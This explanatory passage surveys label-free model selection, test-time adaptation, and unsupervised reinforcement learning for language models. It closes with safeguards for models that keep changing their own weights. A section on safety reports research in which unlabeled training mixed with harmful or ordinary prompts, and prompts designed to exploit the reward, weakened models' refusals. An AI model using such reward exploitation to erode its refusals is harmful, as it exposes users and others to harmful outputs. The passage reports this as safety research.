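A validator is a score used to choose among models or settings without target labels. The simplest is source accuracy, the share of held-out source images that a model labels correctly. It is a reasonable guide when the source and target domains are similar. But the unadapted model was trained only to do well on the source, so it often has the highest source accuracy, and the user ends up choosing it over the adapted models.

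Importance-weighted validation multiplies a model's loss on each held-out source image by the density ratio from the section on covariate shift, then averages the results. It relies on the same assumptions as importance-weighted training, and a few large weights can make it just as noisy.

Deep embedded validation, or DEV, tries to reduce the noise. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compute the weights from each candidate model's features, where the domains usually overlap more than in the raw images. They also use the fact that the weights should average 1. If L is the list of weighted losses and W the list of weights, the estimate is

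mean(L) + η · (mean(W) − 1), with η = −Cov(L, W) / Var(W).

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 source images show fog, foggy images have a weight of 5 and clear ones 0.56, and the true target error is 22.5%. If the validation sample happens to contain 12 foggy images instead, and the model's error rates on clear and foggy images stay the same, the weighted error is 26.4%. The mean weight is 1.09, which shows that fog is overrepresented, and the correction brings the estimate back to 22.5%.

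DEV's original tests were encouraging. When You and colleagues tuned the classifier-discrepancy method on VisDA, the model with the best source accuracy scored 66.4% on the target, the one chosen by DEV scored 72.4%, and the one chosen with target labels scored 72.6%. Choosing with importance weights computed from unadapted features gave a model that scored only 54.7%.

DEV can still fail badly. In Zhao and colleagues' example of perfect alignment, every feature value is equally common in both domains, so every weight is 1. The source error is zero, so importance weighting on those features gives an estimated target error of zero, although every target prediction is wrong. DEV also becomes unstable when the weights barely vary, because computing η involves dividing by their variance. A broken network that gives nearly the same features to every image can therefore get an extremely good score.

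Entropy, another common validator, can give a good score to a model that confidently assigns every image the same label. The information-maximization validator, the first part of SHOT's loss with the sign reversed, avoids this problem but shares SHOT's bias toward predictions spread evenly across classes.

Soft neighborhood density, or SND, checks whether target images have many close neighbors in feature space. With features f_i scaled to length 1 and a temperature τ, it computes

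p_ij = exp(f_i · f_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(f_i · f_k / τ),

where k runs over all images except i. The score is the average entropy of these lists, and a higher score should mean better clusters. If 100 images form four tight clusters of 25, each image has 24 close neighbors and the score is about log 24, or 3.2. If the network maps all 100 images to one cluster, the score rises to log 99, or 4.6, although the network can no longer distinguish the classes.

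ClassAMI clusters the features without using the classifier, then measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. This detects a single-cluster collapse, but it can't detect swapped labels, so a model that labels every member of class A as B and every member of class B as A gets a perfect score.

### What happened when researchers removed the labels

In the "Reality Check" paper, Musgrave and colleagues first tested the algorithms with oracle selection. They reran methods from 20 papers on 19 tasks, with 100 random settings for each method and task. Papers from 2021 had reported that the best method beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the Office-Home task with the largest gap. In the new tests, the largest gap was 7.9 points. Simple entropy minimization averaged 66.7% on Office-Home, slightly above CDAN's 66.0%, while the unadapted model scored 62.6%. Well-tuned old methods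 were therefore much closer to new ones than in the published tables.

They then used validators to choose among all the algorithms, settings and stages of training on 11 tasks. On every task, the model selected with SND was no better than random guessing. The same was true of DEV until the researchers discarded models whose source accuracy was less than 98% of the unadapted model's. With this filter, the models selected with DEV averaged 67.5% accuracy and those selected with information maximization 68.7%, compared with more than 82% for the best available models. The unadapted model averaged 71.5%, although on different images from the same domains.

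DEV probably looked better in 2019 because its task was easier. You et al. used it to choose among a small number of settings for one algorithm, and few of those models were likely to have collapsed. The later study recorded 1.36 million results from many algorithms with widely varying settings, so it included many more collapsed models that a validator might score highly.

In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) studied validators on a million saved models from ten algorithms and 31 tasks. They introduced a validator called ClassAMI and found that another, SND, consistently ranked last. For each algorithm, they then used the validator whose scores best matched target accuracy on average. The table compares this with oracle selection, using averages over 12 tasks each for Office-Home and a 126-class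 version of DomainNet. Minimum class confusion (MCC) trains the network not to divide its predictions between classes it confuses on target images.

| Algorithm and validator | Office-Home, oracle | Office-Home, validator | DomainNet, oracle | DomainNet, validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 63.0% | 63.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| MMD, source accuracy | 66.9% | 63.3% | 56.2% | 50.3% |
| DANN, source accuracy | 68.1% | 63.5% | 57.2% | 50.3% |
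| CDAN, source accuracy | 67.7% | 63.7% | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| MCC, ClassAMI | 71.4% | 68.2% | 61.6% | 60.9% |

The alignment methods lost all of their gain on DomainNet because the unadapted model had the highest source accuracy. MCC kept almost all of its gain on DomainNet and more than half on Office-Home.

Success on these photographs and drawings did not carry over to digits. With MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, the unadapted model scored 57.6%. DANN reached 92.2% when selected with target labels, but selecting by source accuracy again gave the unadapted model. MCC reached 69.0% when selected with target labels and only 49.9% with ClassAMI. Even the results in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to find the best validator for each algorithm.

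### Choosing across algorithms in medical imaging

A hospital has to choose an algorithm as well as its settings. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested both choices with ten algorithms and 13 validators. They trained more than 80,000 models to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and glaucoma in two kinds of retinal image. In each of the 11 scenarios, the hospital, scanner, patient group or imaging technique changed. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on ill patients and on healthy ones, so guessing scores 50%.

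The algorithms usually produced at least one good model. Using target labels to select the best model from any algorithm gave an average of 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of a model trained on labeled target data. Selecting with the best label-free validator for each scenario gave only 78.2%. A hospital would probably do worse, because the best validator differed between scenarios and the hospital would need labels to identify it.

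A fair comparison between adapted models and a model trained only on source data has to use the same selection rule for both, because even the source-only model needs a validator to choose when to stop training. In one brain-scan scenario, the source-only model reached 88.2% when the researchers chose the stopping point with target labels, and 80.9% when they used a variant of DEV. Selecting across all the adapted models with the same variant gave 85.7%. Adaptation therefore helped by almost 5 points when the label-free rule was used for both, but looked harmful when compared with the source-only model chosen with labels.

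The researchers also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if a validator orders models exactly by target accuracy and −1 if it reverses the order. In one retinal scenario, the same validator had a correlation of 0.88 for one algorithm's models and −0.42 for another's. In the brain-scan scenario above, source loss had a correlation of 0.57 among one algorithm's models but −0.04 among the top candidates from all the algorithms.

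Choosing across algorithms is harder partly because some algorithms train on a quantity that a validator measures. An algorithm that minimizes entropy will produce models with low-entropy predictions whether or not they are accurate, so an entropy validator will rank them above models from other algorithms.

One response is to compare the models with one another. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use this procedure:

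1. Every validator nominates one model from each algorithm.
2. The nominated models' predicted probabilities, averaged for each target image, give a reference label.
3. For each class, count what share of the images with that reference label a candidate also assigns to that class.
4. Average these shares over the classes and choose the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the reference labels call 80 patients healthy and 20 ill, and a candidate model's predictions match 72 of the healthy labels and 15 of the ill ones. Its score is the average of the two match rates, (0.90 + 0.75)/2, or about 0.83. A model that calls everyone healthy scores only 0.5. Nominating models within each algorithm first prevents a validator from filling the reference with models trained on that validator's criterion.

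The models this method chose averaged 84.5% over seven scenarios, compared with 81.5% for the best single validator and 90.8% for oracle selection. But agreement is a poor guide when most of the nominated models make the same mistake, because a better model then gets a lower score. In the first medical study, averaging the predictions of validator-selected models gave only 55.1% in one chest X-ray scenario, where the best single validator gave 74.9%. The second study did not include that scenario, so the agreement method has not yet been tested on the hardest known case.

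### Which gains survive on real-world shifts?

Benchmarks of photographs and drawings may also make adaptation look more useful than it is. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets and released the result as WILDS 2.0. The datasets cover problems such as recognizing animals at new camera sites, finding tumors in slides from new hospitals, and detecting toxic comments. The researchers tested alignment, self-training and self-supervised pretraining, and tuned settings on labeled data from separate validation domains, such as a hospital in neither the source nor the target.

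Many methods did no better than ordinary training on the labeled data alone. The only clear successes were on tumor slides and on satellite images of land use. The successful methods relied heavily on data augmentation, which is less developed for text and molecules. Further pretraining on unlabeled text did not help on the text datasets.

Selecting with a labeled validation domain is more realistic than selecting with target labels, but it can still lead to a poor choice. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) found in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* that selecting with the standard validation set lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on four WILDS classification tasks, including both of the successful ones.

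*SKADA-Bench* (2024) extends selection without target labels to simulated shifts and several kinds of real data. It scores adaptation methods both with and without target labels, so readers can see how much each result depends on them. It mostly covers older methods that do not train deep networks.

Across these studies, the best-supported gains come from MCC and similar methods on images of everyday objects, and from augmentation-based methods on a few real image datasets. The evidence for alignment is weaker because much of its advantage disappears when selection uses no target labels.

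### Selection during test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation makes selection harder because the data arrive only once. By the time a user sees that a step size was too large, the model may already have collapsed, and every later prediction depends on the earlier updates. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods and identified this dependence between batches as a major obstacle to choosing settings. In its tests, results also varied greatly with the starting model, and no method handled all common kinds of shift even with well-chosen settings.

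*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) used label-free scores to choose each method's settings. The scores worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but the only consistently good strategies used either a few labeled test images or the pretraining data. Only one method was robust to the choice of settings, and it reset the model at every step, which fits the earlier evidence on collapse.

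Researchers can also tune on one set of shifts and test on another. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all settings on the ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for development, then using them unchanged on other datasets. This avoids using test labels to choose settings, but it assumes that settings suited to artificial noise and blur will also suit the real shift. The paper also advises testing against well-tuned simple baselines and on the most robust models available.

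The order of the stream can change which method looks best. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, ran the same methods on ImageNet-C in two ways, as one continuous stream and with a reset whenever the corruption changed. These are the errors:

| Method | Continuous stream | Reset at each change |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 70.9% | 56.9% |
| CoTTA | 69.8% | 61.5% |
| SAR | 60.7% | 56.2% |
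| EATA without its weight penalty | 56.9% | 52.0% |

Tent beats CoTTA by 4.6 points with resets but loses by 1.1 points without them. The resets also signal when conditions change, which is information a real deployment would usually lack. Tent's results in the AcTTA study showed that batch size can matter even more.

Standard tests also don't limit how long a method takes to adapt. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) instead have the data arrive at a constant rate. If a method takes three times as long as the interval between batches, it can adapt to only one batch in three. Under this rule, simple, fast methods can beat newer, slower ones. For example, SHOT (2020) did better than SAR (2023).

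### What a few target labels buy

A handful of target labels may add little to the training of a large network but still show that a candidate is broken. That is a reason to use them for selection, even though Musgrave et al. and You et al. argue that anyone with target labels should train on them instead.

Accuracy estimates from a few labeled target images are noisy. If a model is 85% accurate, an estimate from 25 randomly chosen labeled images has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/25), or about 7 percentage points. When a user compares hundreds of models on the same 25 images, some mediocre ones will look excellent by chance.

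In the first medical study, Xiong and colleagues chose the model with the highest accuracy on a small random sample of labeled target images. With the smallest sample, 5 brain scans or 1% of the validation images for the other tasks, average accuracy was 74.8%. With the largest, 25 brain scans or 5% of the images, it was 79.5%, slightly better than the 78.2% of the best validator, which a hospital could not have identified in advance. In the worst failure, a chest X-ray scenario where averaging predictions gave 55.1%, labeling 1% of the images gave 77.1%. Labeling can still take considerable work, since 1% of the largest X-ray dataset is more than 260 images.

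Choosing which images to label makes each label more useful. If two models agree on 900 of 1,000 images, only the other 100 can show which is more accurate, and random sampling spends nine labels in ten on images that can't separate them. CODA, the method of Kay and colleagues, applies this idea to many models at once:

1. Average all the models' predictions to get provisional labels, and use these to estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes.
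2. Calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate.
3. Ask a person to label the image that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.
4. Update the estimates and repeat.

On 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within 1 point of the best more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Twelve of the tasks involved choosing among DomainNet models from ten adaptation algorithms. CODA did worse than labeling randomly chosen examples on two language datasets with unbalanced classes. On one of them, it chose a model that gave every input the same label because it had underestimated the imbalance.

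Labels can also correct a model while it adapts. WISE-ATTA, by Huzaifa and colleagues, uses labels when the model is confident about an unusually large share of the batch. It picks the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slow average of its past weights. One label for every 320 images (five batches of 64) cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 58.0% to 53.9%.

On the continuous ImageNet-C stream, WISE-ATTA had an error of 53.3% with one label per batch, compared with 56.9% for the best label-free method in the table above. With resets at each change of corruption, the label-free method reached 52.0% and WISE-ATTA 51.6%. The labels therefore seem to help mainly by limiting error accumulation, and well-timed resets can provide much of the same benefit. In the same study, methods that use labels this way became much less accurate when the labels came late, which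 is a serious limitation for a hospital that waits days for a confirmed diagnosis.

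## What happens when language models learn from unlabeled prompts?

Language models often get better at math when they train on unlabeled problems, mostly because they use existing skills more consistently. But long training can make them collapse, and mixing in other kinds of prompts can change how often they comply with harmful requests.

### Learning with and without weight changes

A language model can adapt to new text without changing its weights. During in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. With stored memory, software saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later prompts. In both cases, deleting the text removes its influence. A weight update, however, affects the response to every later prompt, including those from other users of the same model, and undoing it means restoring the old weights.

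*TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds feedback to the prompt about whether the model's answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate with this feedback than with misleading feedback, though even misleading feedback gave higher accuracy than none. The methods below change the weights by fixed rules, and a later section covers models that edit their own weights.

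### Test-time reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. For math problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known answer with a majority vote:

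1. Sample 64 responses to a problem and extract the final answer from each.
2. Use the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Train on 32 of the responses, making the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with the updated model, whose responses decide the next vote.

The training step uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same problem:

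A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R_i is the reward of response i. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive A_i and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

Suppose the correct answer is 70. If 32 of the 64 responses say 70 and the rest give scattered wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Correct responses get +1 and wrong ones −1, as they would with the true label.

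Now suppose 24 responses give 80, 16 give the correct answer, 70, and 24 give other answers. Because 80 wins the vote, the 24 responses that gave it get +1.29 and the 16 correct ones get −0.77. Each update makes the correct answer rarer, and so less likely to win the next vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this failure.

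More samples don't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a problem with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ. The chance that a vote of m samples differs from the model's more likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is 60%, the vote is wrong at most 27% of the time with 65 samples and 0.6% of the time with 257. The same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right if ρ is 40%. In that case, extra samples make a wrong majority more certain, and nobody can distinguish it from a correct one without outside information.

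Zuo and colleagues point out that many rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. If 8 responses share a wrong answer and the other 56 give scattered wrong answers, 56 of the 64 rewards are correct. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from a hard competition, the vote picked the correct answer on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example above, GRPO gives the 8 wrongly rewarded responses +2.65 each and the other 56 only −0.38, so the main effect is still to reinforce a wrong answer.

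### Rewarding confidence directly

Other methods reward low entropy, as Tent does for image models. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and computes a probability distribution p_t over all possible tokens at each step. RENT, introduced by Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, gives a response of T tokens the reward

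R = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t),

the negative of its average entropy. Among several responses to a problem, training then favors the ones the model was most confident about while writing. Unlike majority voting, this also works for long free-form responses, which rarely match word for word.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal et al. (2025) tested three versions of entropy minimization. The first trains the model directly to lower the entropy of its own outputs, the second uses negative entropy as a reward, and the third adjusts the model's output scores during generation without changing any weights. On Qwen-7B, the reward version matched or beat strong reinforcement-learning baselines that used 60,000 labeled examples.

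*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* combines voting with entropy. Its method, EMPO, groups responses by meaning and rewards each response by its group's share of the total, so if 10 of 16 responses agree, each of the 10 gets 10/16. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on math benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%.

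### How large are the gains?

The table shows Zuo and colleagues' results for accuracy before and after majority-vote training. They trained separately on each benchmark's unlabeled questions and then tested on the same questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are American high school competitions, MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
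|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

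AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is about 8 more problems solved. Gains carried over to other benchmarks, so the models weren't just memorizing answers to the training questions. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter math model did almost as well as one trained on the true answers to the same questions.

Some of the improvement probably comes from more concise responses. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 45 points as its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose by only 17 points.

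The method also needs a lot of computation. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, sampling 5,120 responses per problem. *SelectTTRL* (2026) argues that using the same amount of computation on every problem is wasteful, partly because a model's responses to a hard problem may agree on a wrong answer.

### New ability or more consistent use of old ability?

Most of the evidence suggests that these methods sharpen what a model already does. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, model majority-vote training as a trade-off between reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If the model gives the majority answer with probability p, the best choice after one round is

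p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the wrong answer 80 in the example above rises from 37.5% to 62%, 82% and 92% over three rounds, while the correct answer falls from 25% to 3%. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time. Real updates move the probabilities only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction.

They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Its answer switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

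Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately can't explain all of the improvement. If that were the only effect, accuracy could not exceed the share of problems on which the first majority was right, but in one test by Zuo and colleagues, average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that level. Training on some problems must therefore have changed the majority on others. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong still raised accuracy on two other benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that training also strengthens general habits, such as a useful style of reasoning, which help with other problems even when the reinforced answer is wrong.

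Reinforcement learning with true answers may have a similar limit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that this training makes a model more likely to answer correctly on a single try but reduces the number of problems it can solve at least once in many tries. For example, a model that used to solve a problem once in 200 tries may no longer solve it.

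### Why can random rewards help?

Some models improve even when the rewards contain no information about the answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%:

| Reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Majority answers | 27.1 points |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 points |
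| A coin toss for each response | 21.4 points |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 points |

The misleading and random rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models. These rewards also did little for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model's training data. In Shao and colleagues' tests, majority-vote training often failed outside the Qwen family, which conflicts with the Llama gains in the previous table. The two groups used different settings, so neither result rules out the other.

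Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. This increase can't explain the whole gain in accuracy, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, even using code every time would have added only 11.5 percentage points.

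Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 2% probability can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. Random updates could therefore favor behaviors that are already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and links the gains to how strong the model already is.

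*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to leaked test questions instead. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. But leaks can't fully explain the effect either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, and argues that the effect depends on how well a model already fits the task.

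In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far, using saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. Early versions barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards but little with random ones, and versions from the final stage sometimes improved greatly with random rewards. The test problems were synthetic, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

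Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of a model on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9, so the model's starting state matters as well as the quality of the responses. The task description also matters. When they replaced the math questions with random tokens, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% as long as the prompt asked the model to solve a math problem. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

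The largest gains in this study come from the best of 16 or 32 runs. With the earlier version's responses, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. As with oracle selection, someone without labels couldn't tell which run was best.

For judging methods without labels, the most useful comparison is between their gains and those from random rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are averages over five benchmarks:

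| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unadapted model) | 50.2% |
| Random | 52.8% |
| Correct format only | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7% |

Random rewards did as well as a reward for formatting. Comparing these results with the unadapted score suggests that a third to a half of the apparent gain does not depend on which answers the method rewards. The rest is a real advantage for this model. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems, so it is weak evidence that entropy is the better reward.

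### Collapse under long training

As in continual test-time adaptation, accuracy tends to rise and then fall. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings for each. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the true answer. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model's answers to the same problem increasingly agreed even when they were wrong. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found.

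The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each added token lowers that probability. Ten tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of about 60%, while 100 tokens at 99% each have about 37%. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with near certainty. Performance with majority voting also declined, but more slowly.

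Training for 600 steps was stable with 32 or 128 problems but always collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026) offers an explanation in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Each problem pushes the model toward the answer it prefers for that problem. Because all the problems share weights, they also strengthen any slight general preference, such as a bias toward the answer 0. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on each answer, so the general preference has more time to grow and override the individual answers.

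Ding works this out for N problems with two possible answers and three votes each. If p is the probability of the preferred answer on each problem, the average push toward it is F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at 0.096 when p is 79%. In simulations, collapse begins when

λ² N log(0.096 / F(p))

exceeds about 2.6, where λ measures how strongly the problems share a preference. With p = 62% and λ = 0.1, this happens at about 500 problems. With λ = 0.2, it takes only about 125. If p starts above 79%, a small shared preference dies out. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, collapse stopped, but the theory was poor at predicting which of the transformer's training runs would collapse, and nobody has measured λ in a large language model.

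These results suggest that short training on a small set of questions is fairly safe, and He and colleagues recommend it. The results are less informative about a public service that keeps learning from a long stream of prompts. For longer training, He and colleagues suggest rewards based on external checks, such as running the model's code or checking its proofs, because these checks don't get worse as the model changes.

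### What happens to safety?

Real users send more than math problems. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested majority-vote training on five Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. These models had already learned to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The researchers trained them on AMC problems, either alone or mixed with harmful prompts from one of three collections. Each mixture had 60% as many harmful prompts as math problems. An automated judge then measured how often each model complied with other harmful prompts from the same collection.

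Training on math alone changed compliance by at most 6 percentage points in 14 of 15 combinations of model and collection. In the other combination, compliance fell from 35% to 5%.

When the unlabeled prompts included harmful ones, compliance fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in one. In the last case, Qwen-1.5B's compliance rose from 82% to 94% on prompts that already worked well against it. Small changes may be noise, since one unadapted model's compliance rate on the same collection was 0% in one experiment and 18% in another.

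On the collection where Qwen-1.5B became more compliant, Qwen-0.5B went from 74% compliance to zero. This conflicts with Khattar and colleagues' conclusion that the vote reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. The way the software counts votes can explain the reversal. It takes the last token of each response as the answer, and refusals tend to end alike, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 40 of 64 responses comply but each ends with a different token, and 24 refuse and end with the same one, refusal wins the vote. The tendency toward refusal therefore results partly from the scoring rule, and another rule could favor compliance.

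Adding harmful prompts lowered math accuracy in all 15 combinations, by 1.5 to 14 points compared with training on math alone, even though the researchers trained for longer to allow for the extra prompts. Qwen-1.5B, for example, rose from 24.0% to 37.7% with math alone but only to 32.3–36.0% with the mixtures. In eight combinations, all with Llama models, accuracy ended below that of the unadapted model. Some models started reusing stock phrases across unrelated problems, and one often answered 0. This resembles the shared preference in Ding's theory, although Khattar and colleagues did not test that explanation.

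When the researchers mixed in 50 harmless, ordinary instructions instead, compliance with harmful requests rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The largest rise was in Llama-3B, from 4% to 20%. The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for following ordinary instructions makes it more willing to follow any instruction. Math accuracy again ended lower than after training on math alone.

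Khattar and colleagues also designed prompts to exploit the reward. In the worst case, the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance on one collection rose from almost nothing to 45%, and its math accuracy fell to 3.3%. Compliance also rose significantly in both Qwen models, although two other combinations of model and prompts showed no lasting rise. A filter that gave a reward only when the majority answer was a number prevented the side effects of ordinary harmful prompts in one small model but failed against the designed prompts. Ordinary instructions were enough to weaken refusals, whereas the image attacks described earlier required the attacker to craft poisoned inputs.

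The study is small, with one math benchmark of 83 problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It also uses no penalty for moving away from the original model. Larger models with stronger safety training may react differently. But the results show that testing a model after it adapts to math alone is a poor way to predict how it will behave after adapting to a mixture of prompts.

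## How can a system that changes itself be kept safe?

Operators can limit the harm from a self-changing model by keeping a fixed version to fall back on, restricting how far the model may move from it, and checking for errors as it changes. Without target labels, none of these measures can guarantee that the model is accurate on the inputs it currently receives. A frozen model can also fail. HRNet lost more than half its score in fog with its weights unchanged, and Maharana and colleagues point out that a frozen model can't recover from shifts its developers did not anticipate. Operators need to know whether the adapting model makes fewer errors than the frozen one on the same inputs, and how soon anyone would notice if that changed.

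### What a test before release no longer covers

A release test measures the error of one set of weights. A frozen model is deployed with those same weights, so the result stays informative as long as the inputs stay similar. Tent starts changing the weights after the first batch, and the tested version is lost unless someone saved a copy. A car that runs Tent on 30 frames a second in batches of 64 makes about 13,500 updates in eight hours.

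Answers also stop being repeatable. A hospital that runs the same scan on Monday and Friday may get two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that install identical copies of a model end up with different ones, because each copy learns from the patients at its hospital. If one hospital discovers a dangerous error, the manufacturer can't assume the other copy makes the same error, or that a correction tested on one copy works on the other.

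This also makes accidents harder to investigate. To reproduce a wrong prediction, investigators need the weights from that moment and, if the model recomputes its normalization statistics, the other images in the batch. Without saved weights, they have to start from the source model and replay every image in its original order, along with any random choices the method made. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping all those images. Saving weights is easier when only a few of them change. ResNet-50 has about 53,000 learned scales and shifts, which take up 0.2 megabytes, so saving them after each of 13,500 updates would take about 3 gigabytes. Saving all 25.6 million weights each time would take about 1.4 terabytes.

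### Fallbacks and limits

| Safeguard | Labels needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on disagreement with a frozen copy | None | Error no higher than the frozen model's error plus the cap |
| Limit on weight changes | None | Weights that stay near their source values |
| Rollback | None | An exact return to earlier weights |
| Re-testing on fixed examples | Source labels | An estimate of current error on source-like inputs |
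| Risk monitor | Source labels | A limited chance of false alarms, if an assumption about target errors holds |
| Entropy monitor | None, but it needs source inputs | A limited chance of an alarm when prediction entropies have not changed |

The cap in the first row works because the adapted model can be wrong only where the frozen model is also wrong or where the two disagree. If an operator runs both models and lets the adapted one overrule the frozen one on at most 5% of inputs, adaptation can raise or lower the error by at most 5 percentage points. On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, Tent cut the average error by almost 25 points, so it must have changed at least that share of the predictions. This cap would have blocked most of that gain. The cap also limits error only relative to the frozen model, so if the frozen model is wrong 82% of the time, the cap allows an error of 87%.

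Small step sizes and penalties like EATA's limit how far the weights move. They add little computation, but a shift of the same size can change a few predictions or nearly all of them, depending on which weights move.

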